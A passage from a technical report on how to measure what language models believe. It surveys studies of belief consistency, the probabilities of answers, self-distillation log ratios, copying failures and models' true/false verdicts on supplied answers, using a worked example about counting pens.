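Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since offered evidence of that kind. They start from the *interpretationist* view, on which a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they put sixteen prompts to the model, asking for probability judgements,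 decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all sixteen outputs with one number per case, $z$, between 0 and 1. For a yes/no decision $j$, the chance of a yes followed

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\big(z/(1-z)\big)$. The positive slope means that a higher $z$ always makes a yes more likely, as a belief in the relevant fact should.

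The researchers inferred $z$ from some of the outputs and used it to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

Someone who treats belief as a useful summary of behaviour can therefore argue that no bridge principle is needed. "Yes", "Probably" and a bet at two to one can all be noisy readings of the same $z$, and no single prompt has to be the correct one. This argument doesn't establish the internal cause that Keeling and Street asked about, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their evidence also comes from answers that the models wrote themselves, so it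 doesn't support using a forced likelihood until someone shows that the likelihood rises and falls with $z$.

### Three questions a probability can answer

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) raises another problem, which is that a good model should give different probabilities depending on what the prompt calls for. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 80% of the time, out of habit. There are then three correct probabilities a model could give "heads".

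- A model that continues ordinary text should give it 0.8, because that is how often the word occurs there. Wagner and Abend call this the *completion distribution*.
- A model that has to guess an unseen toss should give it 1. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on only 60% of occasions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. This is the *response distribution*.
- A model that has to state the chance of heads should write "60%". This is the *event distribution*, and the number is in the text of the reply, not in the probability of any token.

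The first stage of training, on large amounts of existing text, fits the model to the completion distribution. Later training, which rewards good answers to instructions, moves it towards the response distribution. If a model is 60% sure of somebody's birth date, it should give that date every time. Wagner and Abend therefore reject the common practice of reading the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. When researchers find that instruction-trained models are "overconfident" by this measure, they may only have found that the models give their best guess.

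An instruction can change which distribution is relevant even if the scored word stays the same. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 study by Hu and Levy for expecting the same probabilities after the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" and after a question asking which word is most likely to come next. The probability of "are" should match its frequency after the fragment, but it should be close to 1 after the question if "are" is the most frequent continuation. The rewrite probe makes a larger change of this kind by replacing a question about pens with a request to repeat a text. The best response to that request is the text, whether or not it is true. If the prompt says "verify", truth affects which response is best, but only where the model would detect a mistake.

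The argument also applies to answer frequency. A model can give the same answer in every sample and be only 60% sure of it. Frequency can also understate how reliable an answer is. If many independent judges each have a 60% chance of getting a question right, the majority is almost certain to be right, even though only about 60% of the judges chose the winning answer.

Wagner and Abend describe ideal models, but real models fall somewhere between the three distributions. In the experiment with stored competition solutions described earlier, average log-probability partly separated right answers from wrong ones, so it can be evidence about correctness without being a degree of confidence.

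Wagner and Abend think that, of the uses they examine, only asking the model to state a probability is aimed at the event distribution, and that its success depends heavily on the model. Keeling and Street trust single reports of this kind least. For strong models, Smolin and Wilder's data favour Wagner and Abend's view. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power available from all the other outputs combined. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' reported confidence broke basic rules of probability, so a stated probability also needs checking.

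### Four tests of a belief measurement

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling a model's internal representation a belief. The representation should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, be coherent, take the same form across subjects, and help determine what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein apply these standards to internal activations because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model.

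Coherence and use also apply to scores computed from outputs. Splitting coherence in two and adding a condition from this report's working definition gives four tests. The attitude should appear without anyone supplying it, survive rewording, fit with the answers to related questions, and guide later behaviour. This combination is the report's own. It omits accuracy and uniformity because they describe how a measurement performs over many questions, while the rewrite probe is supposed to reveal something about a single question.

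**A belief should appear without being supplied in the prompt.** Herrmann and Levinstein don't include this condition in their standards, and they allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs from what it reads in a prompt. But supplied text can have a large effect. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models showed high confidence and accuracy when the prompt contained evidence that matched the question, and lower confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. A model's own reasoning can also matter. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability, and about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The condition therefore separates a belief the model already had from one it may have just acquired. A rewrite likelihood fails it by design, because the prompt contains the solution.

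Keeling and Street support testing whether a measurement of belief survives rewording, as do Herrmann and Levinstein. The measurement should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, because they describe the same situation. A rewrite likelihood can pass this test for the wrong reason, because a model that copies well gives a high score to any wording it has just read. The test would be harder to pass if the investigator showed the model one wording of the solution and scored another, although the content would still come from the prompt.

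**Fitting with related answers.** *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies this idea by checking whether a model that gets a fact right also gets neighbouring facts right. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures how far a set of credences is from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. For a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its denial, one version of the measure gives (0.8 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.04, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3.

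The invented rewrite scores for the pens question do far worse. The token "69" scored 0.995 when the prompt contained the correct solution, and "79" scored 0.953 when it contained the corrupted one. Rosa can't have both 69 and 79 pens left, so credences in the two answers should total at most 1, but these scores total 1.948. The measure gives 0.90, and the nearest coherent pair is about 0.52 and 0.48. The model in that example preferred 69 to 79 by 0.9 to 0.05, so making the scores coherent doesn't recover its preference. Because the scores come from two different prompts, they are valid as probabilities of text and conflict only when an investigator reads both as credences.

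Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a belief to guide later behaviour. Smolin and Wilder test a version of this standard when they predict decisions from stated probabilities. For the pens question, an investigator could start a new conversation, leave out the solution, and ask how many pens each of three friends would get if Rosa shared out what she has left. A model that relies on 69 will answer 23. The test wouldn't work in the original conversation, because the model could read 69 from the prompt. If, over many questions, high rewrite likelihoods for correct solutions went with correct follow-up answers, and high likelihoods for corrupted solutions didn't, the rewrite likelihood would be an indirect sign of belief, whatever its other faults.

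### What a failed test shows

A score may fail these tests because it measures the model's confidence poorly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in an answer from the *estimators* that researchers use to approximate it. A poor estimator can produce incoherent scores even if the confidence itself is coherent. The incoherent pair of scores above, for example, came from a model with a clear preference for 69.

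Herrmann and Levinstein drew a similar conclusion about activation probes. Adding negated sentences to a dataset of common facts cut the accuracy of one kind of probe from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, and they attributed the drop to the probing technique. Hess and Levine leave open whether large incoherence means that the model has no beliefs about the matter or that the probes missed the mechanisms that carry them.

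To argue that a model has no degrees of belief, one would need failures across many different measurements. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study come closest to supporting this, since no single number predicted their outputs well. But Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief that aren't probabilities.

### The view that models have no beliefs

On another view, searching for a better measurement is misguided because there is no belief to measure. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues from the fact that the network calculates which words are likely to follow other words. It may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he calls it "a profound category mistake" to treat this as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle,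 twinkle", where there is no fact to know. Some of the sequences it predicts are statements, but only people treat those as true or false. The network contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and it cannot check statements against the world or test them by other means, such as agreement with other speakers.

Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether a chatbot built around the network has beliefs, because the chatbot at least behaves. For a simple chatbot, his answer is still no. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his point is about how people should use the word "belief", not about metaphysics. In his view, the word belongs with creatures that find things out and then act differently, such as a person who walks over to a pot to see if it is full. He thinks less caution is needed as developers add vision, tools and bodies.

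*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that words get their meaning on a particular occasion from the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, that language models lack the required attitudes, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. If so, a model's "69" isn't an answer to the question about pens, and a high likelihood for it can't show that the model agrees with anything.

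Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what developers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might also come to track the truth. Shanahan had anticipated a reply like this, and he maintains that no internal mechanism can make up for the missing contact with the world. The two sides therefore disagree about whether tracking the truth internally is enough for belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) objects that arguments for denying models any mental life tend to assume what they set out to prove. It defends the modest view that models could have beliefs that differ from human ones, as animals' beliefs may.

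Teacher forcing examines the network in the state where Shanahan finds the word "belief" least appropriate. The investigator chooses every token, so the model does nothing that could count as behaviour. Someone who shares Shanahan's view can still ask whether a rewrite likelihood predicts what the model will write when it generates text on its own, but would describe a positive result as a fact about the model's dispositions.

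## Experiments that show the model the reference solution

No published study runs the verify-or-rewrite probe. The closest large body of work is on *on-policy self-distillation*, a training method in which one model plays two roles. The *student* reads only the question and writes a reply. The *teacher*, usually a frozen copy of the same model, reads the question and the reference solution, then assigns a probability to each token of the student's reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, in the hope that the student learns to write as if it had seen the solution. Robert and Qader (2026) review the method's use in mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and put the field at more than two hundred works.

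The scores from before training are closest to the rewrite probe because they measure how adding the reference to the prompt changes a model's probabilities. The student and teacher start with the same weights, so if they also run in the same mode, any difference between their probabilities comes from the prompt.

### How the scoring differs from the rewrite probe

The sample teacher prompt that Robert and Qader give is close to a rewrite instruction. It contains the problem "What is 3 × 4?", the solution "12", and a request to read the solution and then produce one's own reasoning. But the teacher never writes that reasoning. The investigator appends the student's reply and reads off the teacher's probabilities in one forward pass. If $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the student's reply and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, the token's *log ratio* is

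$$d_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, r, I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive value means the model assigns the token a higher probability when the reference is in its context. If the student assigns "69" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.96, the log ratio is ln 1.6, or about 0.47.

If we scored the reference instead of the student's reply and summed the log ratios, we would get the log of the rewrite likelihood minus the log of the question-only likelihood. The two designs therefore apply the same formula to different texts. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*. Their single objective covers both self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning, and in ordinary fine-tuning the scored text is the reference itself.

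Unlike a model under the rewrite probe, a self-distillation teacher can copy only where the student's wording happens to match the reference. The log ratio is therefore a better test of whether a model can use a reference to recognise a correct solution that is worded differently. But this design can't score a solution the student never writes. Gekhman and colleagues could score correct answers that never appeared in their samples because they forced the answer itself.

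Copying still affects the log ratio, because a reply that resembles the reference gains from the resemblance. Suppose three students answer the pens question. These numbers are invented:

| Student's reply | Log ratio from wording | Log ratio from the final number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, worded like the reference | +0.69 | +0.47 | +1.16 |
| Correct, by a different route | −4.16 | +0.47 | −3.69 |
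| Ends in 79, worded like the reference | +0.69 | −3.40 | −2.71 |

The reply that takes a different route contains six wording choices, to each of which the teacher assigns half the probability that the student did. Together they lower its log ratio more than the wrong answer lowers the third reply's. Whether real log ratios follow correctness or resemblance to the reference solution is therefore an empirical question.

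### Three checks on the log ratio

In an ideal case, a log ratio would show exactly how much a token helps. Suppose a model continuing from some point succeeds in half of its attempts, but in 80% of those where it writes a particular token next. By Bayes' rule, that token is 1.6 times as common among successful attempts as among all attempts, and 0.4 times as common among failures. The natural logarithm of 1.6/0.4 is 1.39, which is also the rise in the log-odds of success. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu et al., 2026) uses this identity to explain the method's appeal. But the method's log ratio is sure to match that rise only if one prompt makes the model predict each token as often as it occurs next in successful attempts, and the other prompt does the same for failed attempts. Two texts labelled "helpful" and "harmful" may not have that effect, since they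 may also differ in length, format and the numbers they reveal.

The researchers therefore propose three checks, which they ran mainly with gpt-oss-20b on the thirty competition problems of AIME 2025. A separate model read the problem, the reference solution and the student's full reasoning, then wrote two explanations, a helpful one with some numbers hidden and a plausible but wrong one. The teacher prompt contained one of these explanations instead of the reference solution. The main score was the log-probability of the student's tokens after the helpful explanation minus their log-probability after the wrong one.

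The researchers averaged a processed version of the score over each reply and measured how often a correct reply scored higher than an incorrect one. The result was 0.505, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Adjusting for reply length lowered it to 0.474.

An external judge given the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time. The judge was a different model, so this doesn't prove that gpt-oss-20b could have done the same, but it shows that likelihoods can fail to reflect correctness even when the prompt contains enough information to judge it.

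The simpler comparison, between the helpful text and no text, gave an average log ratio of −0.033 per token for correct replies and −0.050 for incorrect ones. At any position, the log ratio averaged over the tokens the student might have written equals minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. So a drop in the score of the student's own text is normal and doesn't show that the teacher treats the content as wrong. Only the difference between correct and incorrect replies is relevant to correctness, and it is small, at 0.017 per token.

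The same check gave good results in biology. The researchers used Qwen3-8B and added only one sentence to the teacher's prompt, which stated the correct answer. The average log ratio separated correct replies from incorrect ones with a score of 0.924 when the model answered directly, and 0.813 when it wrote a reasoning trace first. Among replies to the same question, the scores were 0.833 and 0.709. A likelihood measured with the answer in view can therefore be quite informative about correctness. The two experiments differ in model, subject, prompt and training method, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results.

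Feedback on a student's reply tends to share the reply's content, so the reply may score well because it matches the feedback, whether or not it is correct. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by scoring each reply with feedback on a different reply to the same problem. In the mathematics experiment, feedback on the reply being scored gave a separation of 0.588, while two versions of feedback on other replies gave 0.512 and 0.416. The 0.416 rose to 0.587 when they compared only replies to the same problem, so changing the source of the feedback did not produce a reliable score.

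Ordinary self-distillation doesn't have this dependence, because the reference solution exists before the student writes. The rewrite probe fully reintroduces it, because the text in the prompt is identical to the scored text.

Training programs rarely use the raw log ratio as the score. They may subtract its average over the possible tokens, which can turn a negative score into a positive one, and they may clip extreme values or weight some tokens more heavily. The researchers added five such versions of the score to training that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for the reward alone. In biology, where the score had passed the first check, training with it raised accuracy by 27 to 28 points.

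The rewrite probe involves no training, but it does average the token probabilities. An investigator could apply the first check to it by collecting many correct and incorrect solutions and testing whether the rewrite likelihood separates the two groups.

### Which replies and which tokens change

Even for one model and one reference, the relationship between the log ratio and correctness can change sign. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. All six end in the same answer, but they range from the bare answer, at 13 tokens on average, to a full reasoning trace of nearly 5,000. Before any training, the researchers scored replies from Qwen3-1.7B to 512 of the problems and subtracted the average log ratio of the incorrect replies from that of the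 correct ones.

With the full trace in the teacher's prompt, correct replies gained more than incorrect ones when the student had answered directly. When the student had first written a long reasoning trace, incorrect replies gained more. The teacher ran in reasoning mode in both cases, so the results for direct replies also reflect the difference between the teacher's mode and the student's. Still, scoring only the direct replies would have led to the opposite conclusion from scoring only the replies with reasoning.

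Other work favours resemblance as an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study by Harne and colleagues in which the teacher followed the reference's route more closely than it tracked correctness. Much of the training signal fell on punctuation and common function words, and the training loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect replies.

The changes are very uneven across a reply. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the fifth of positions where the student was least certain of the next token accounted for 65–71% of the total absolute log ratio in instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two models. Such uncertainty is often about how to continue the solution, and there can be several acceptable ways. The differences between teacher and student also shrank towards the end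 of long replies in all five models tested. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a disproportionate share of the divergence in the first quarter of the text they scored. A long reply's average can therefore depend heavily on its opening, even though the disputed number comes near the end.

In both direct replies and long traces, all six versions of the reference made the model less likely, on average, to write words it uses to reconsider its work, such as "wait", "but" and "check". This matters for the instruction to verify, because a model that has read a solution may be less likely to express doubts about it, whatever it would have concluded alone. However, the measurement covered only one small model, and the prompt did not ask for verification.

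### Replacing the reference

If a visible reference works because it contains the right solution, an unrelated text should have little effect. Li and colleagues tested this on ten models by keeping the students' replies fixed and changing only the text in the teacher's prompt.

| Text added to the teacher's prompt | Average absolute log ratio | Positions where teacher and student had the same top token |
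|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.039 | 98.0% |
| Unrelated problem and its solution | 0.100 | 95.0% |
| Full reference solution | 0.151 | 93.3% |
| Reasoning trace and reference solution | 0.224 | 90.6% |

An unrelated solution shifted the probabilities about two-thirds as much as the correct one, and more than twice as much as the correct answer alone. The size of the shift depends heavily on the amount and kind of text in the prompt, so an investigator can't use it to measure how much the model learned about the answer. The shifts are absolute values, so they don't show whether the correct and unrelated solutions moved the same tokens in the same direction.

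A larger shift wasn't more useful either. Adding a reasoning trace to the reference raised the initial divergence for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.141 to 0.218 but lowered accuracy after training from 35.3% to 30.8%. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with bare answers and with short descriptions of a strategy or type of problem. The best choice varied with the student's size and the task, and the initial divergence did not predict it.

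The evidence on wrong references is students' accuracy after training, which is less directly related to the rewrite probe than token probabilities are. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that saw only an integer answer. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9%, whether the integers were correct or wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.7 points with another problem's answer in the prompt, 1.8 points with no reference, 2.4 points with the correct answer and 3.1 points with a polished solution. The difference between the polished solution and no reference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions.

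Whole solutions to other problems can work as well as the right one. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a different problem with its solution, and told it that this was neither a solution to the student's problem nor a hint. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher saw the right solutions, and to 55.8% when it saw solutions to other problems. Across three models and three competitions, solutions to other problems gave the highest average accuracy in eight of nine cases. The type of text still mattered, since physics solutions worked much less well than mathematical ones and many replies then repeated endlessly.

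Part of the gain in some of these experiments comes from the teacher's reasoning mode rather than from any added text. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first, and researchers often pair a student that answers directly with a teacher that reasons first. The student then learns some of the teacher's reasoning habits. With this pairing, Li and colleagues found an average accuracy of 56.2% when the teacher's prompt included the full solution and 55.4% when it didn't.

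By contrast, seeing the final answer made a large difference when Ichihara and colleagues put both roles of Qwen3-4B in direct mode. Training with a teacher that saw only the problem lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.2% to 1.2%, while training with a teacher that also saw the answer lowered it to 18.7%.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Robert and Qader point out that a single AIME problem shifts a score by more than three points, that two runs with different random seeds can differ by fifteen points, and that even random training signals can improve Qwen models. The results establish that an improvement with the right reference isn't evidence that the model used its content, unless the same experiment fails with a wrong or unrelated reference. They don't establish that a wrong answer helps as much as a right one.

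A visible reference can also lead a model to write things it would almost never write alone. Zuin and colleagues used problems whose reference solutions follow an undisclosed convention, such as arithmetic in base nine or directions rotated by 90 degrees. For example, one cell down from (−2, 3) is normally (−2, 2), but with rotated directions it is (−3, 3). Both models began with less than 2% accuracy on the rotated problems, compared with 20–26% on the same kind of problem with ordinary directions.

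The researchers then compared training on replies the student wrote alone with training on replies the teacher wrote while seeing the reference. On tasks with these unusual conventions, the teacher's replies raised accuracy much more, so the teacher must often have followed a convention that the model rarely followed when given only the question. *Le Critique* (2026) warns of the same possibility in training, where a teacher that relies on its extra context may favour reasoning the student can't reproduce. For the rewrite probe, this result means that a model can follow a supplied solution even when its own answer would nearly always be different.

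### Solutions written with the answer in view

In self-distillation, the informed model scores text that the student wrote. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the informed model write the text instead. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

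The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. The gap was 27 points on AIME problems and 5 points on school mathematics, and there was no gap on multiple-choice tests that require no derivation. Training on the first set of solutions, cut to match the length of the second, still gave 95.0%, so length didn't cause the gap.

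When the prompt included the answer, 47.4% of solutions stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% when it did not. The researchers describe these early answers as a sign of working backwards from a known result. Among the solutions written with the answer in the prompt, those that stated it early did about 17 points more damage than the rest, after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty.

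Most of the drop in accuracy came from the instruction. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained copy scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Showing the answer lowered accuracy by about one point, while telling the model to reason towards it lowered accuracy by about fifteen. These are accuracies of retrained models, so they can't be converted into token probabilities. But they make it risky to treat "verify this solution" and "rewrite this solution" as interchangeable, since different instructions about the same visible answer can produce very different text.

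The experiment shows that text written with access to the answer comes from a different distribution than text written without it, even when both end in the same correct answer. Filtering on final answers doesn't separate them. The rewrite likelihood is a probability under the distribution with access to the answer.

Qwen3-8B solves most problems of this kind without help, so it may well have given many of the same answers on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model disbelieved the answers it argued towards. We also can't infer what the original model believed from the trained copy's lower accuracy, because training changed the weights.

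### When models fail to copy

Copying can raise the score of a solution the model wouldn't have written, but the opposite can also happen. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, along with random strings that look like cryptographic keys. Every passage was in the prompt, and the program always picked the most probable token. Only an exact match counted as a success.

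Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 45% of the time, Ministral-8B 50% and Qwen3-8B 60%. The models reproduced the random strings correctly only 55% of the time, even though these strings have no content to disagree with. In one of them, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but got every surrounding token right.

Some of these failures had causes other than copying errors. Contracts had the lowest success rate, at 14%, but that task also required the model to find the right clause and output it in a particular data format. Fine-tuning on the task raised the rate above 90% for all three models, which suggests that many failures came from the format or from misjudging where a clause ended. Models also continued past the end of the passage or stopped early in other tasks. For example, one model asked for a laboratory procedure stopped at the end of the first sentence.

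A model can make errors on this scale and still have a high rewrite likelihood. The researchers measured the gap between the model's raw score for the correct token and its score for the strongest competitor. Most correctly copied tokens led by a wide margin, and errors clustered where the gap was close to zero. A token just behind its competitor has a probability a little under one half. If one token in fifty has a probability of 0.45 and the others have 0.99, always picking the most probable token will miscopy the passage, but the passage's length-normalised likelihood is still 0.97.

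The method is weakest when an investigator inspects individual tokens, as the search for a disputed digit requires. A probability of 0.45 for "69" might mean that the model favours another answer, or that it lost its place in the text. Low scores at the start of a sentence are also ambiguous. In the pens solution, a model might give a high probability to ending its reply after "84 − 15 = 69", which would lower the probability of "She" even if the model had no doubt about the arithmetic. If the model would continue past the end of the solution, the score doesn't drop unless the investigator also scores the token that ends the reply.

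The rest of the probability at that position helps distinguish these cases. If most of it goes to 79, the model has a competing answer. If most of it goes to an end-of-reply token, a line break or a different way of writing 69, the problem is more likely to be copying or format. The investigator can also ask the model to rewrite meaningless strings of similar length and layout. If tokens in these strings score low about as often as those in the reference solution, the solution's low scores are weak evidence of disagreement.

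## Experiments that ask the model to judge a supplied answer

If we ask the model whether a supplied answer is true, we don't have to decide whether a low token probability reflects disagreement or bad copying. The word "True" isn't part of the solution, so copying the solution can't raise P(True), the probability the model assigns to that word, but a general tendency to agree with supplied answers can.

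In the 2022 paper that introduced the score, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, credits them with showing that these judgments are sometimes informative. The rewrite probe instead uses an answer from the dataset. In the experiments below, models judge either their own answers or another model's, so the results apply only partly to the probe.

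### How to read and grade a verdict

The same verdict can correspond to several tokens, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. Phalod adds up the probabilities of these variants, does the same for "False", and compares the totals. If $T$ is the set of tokens that mean "True" and $F$ the set that mean "False",

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in T} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in T} p(v) + \sum_{v \in F} p(v)}.$$

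Suppose the variants of "True" have a total probability of 0.36 and those of "False" have 0.04. P(True) is then 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, even though other replies have 60% of the probability. It would also be 0.9 if both totals were a thousand times smaller. The formula applies Keeling and Street's normalised principle to two words. The investigator still needs to check that the model was about to give a verdict.

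Researchers usually measure how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher.

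AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every wrong answer a P(True) of 0.90 and every correct one 0.95 would have a perfect AUROC but would still call every wrong answer true. Studies that report only AUROC can therefore seem to disagree with studies that report only the rate of false acceptance.

### When a model's verdict on its own answer is informative

Phalod tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod took the option with the highest length-normalised likelihood as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one, and then asked the same model whether that answer was correct.

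The table compares the AUROC of P(True) with that of two likelihood scores, one based on the average of the log-probabilities of an option's tokens and the other on their sum. Phalod rescaled each score to add up to 1 across the options.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
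| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were much better than its length-normalised likelihoods at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among the half of its answers with the highest P(True), 12.1% were wrong, compared with 36.2% of the half with the highest length-normalised likelihood. The summed likelihood did nearly as well, at 14.8%, without needing a second prompt. The comparison with the sum is rough because Phalod graded it on the options with the highest summed likelihood, which sometimes differed from those with the highest length-normalised likelihood.

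The verdicts were much less reliable on TruthfulQA, where TinyLlama tended to give a higher P(True) to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it when asked to judge an answer, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for the experiment to establish this.

Phalod also tried a second version of the prompt that differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the change never shifted the AUROC by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620. Length-normalised likelihood scored 0.611, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt's opening sentence.

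Even informative verdicts can be poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for length-normalised likelihood.

The DeepSeek model's result may be weak because its developers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, and reading the verdict from the next token prevents it from doing so. Phalod did not test this explanation. All but one of the other studies of text-only verification below let the model reason before giving its verdict, so they record a yes or no instead of a probability.

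### Asking a question and reading a probability

The 2023 study of "The keys to the cabinet" that Wagner and Abend criticised was an early comparison of two ways to measure models' linguistic knowledge. The researchers read the probabilities that a model gave to words and sentences, and they also asked it about language in a prompt. The models' answers were generally a worse guide to their linguistic knowledge than the probabilities were, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from asking for the next word. The researchers concluded that a bad answer to a prompt asking for a judgement about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

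Wagner and Abend's objection explains why the two methods give different numbers, but it doesn't make a wrong verdict better evidence of ignorance. A model that calls a correct solution to the pens problem false may still be able to solve the problem.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found a similar gap for answers to factual and mathematical questions. They had one model answer a question, then placed the answer directly after the question and computed a second model's *perplexity* on it, which is the reciprocal of the answer's length-normalised likelihood. They also asked the second model whether the answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes".

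In an experiment with eight pairs of models on GSM8K, the verdict had a mean AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. Perplexity scored 0.663 over the full solution and 0.618 over only the final answer. But in the same paper's main comparison, with fifteen pairs, the verdict scored 0.603 and perplexity 0.623. For one pair in both experiments, Qwen2.5-7B judging a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the verdict scored 0.463 in one and 0.643 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so perplexity's large advantage on this dataset may not be reliable.

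The advantage was larger in the main comparison on MMLU, where the verdict scored 0.518 and perplexity 0.749. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Phalod's on ARC-Challenge even though both used Qwen2.5-7B. In the MMLU experiment, the first model's answer was a single token, so its likelihood under the second model showed how readily that model would choose the same option. Phalod averaged the likelihood over the words of an option. Gorbett and Jana also used the probability of "Yes" alone, while Phalod compared "True" with "False", and this difference affected the results in Guo and colleagues' tests.

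These experiments compare one model's verdict on another with a question-only likelihood, which comes from a prompt that doesn't contain the answer. They therefore don't directly test a rewrite likelihood. The best result on GSM8K, an AUROC of 0.898, came from a third method, which required the second model to write its own full solution so that the researchers could check whether the two final answers matched.

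### Verdicts that favour familiar answers

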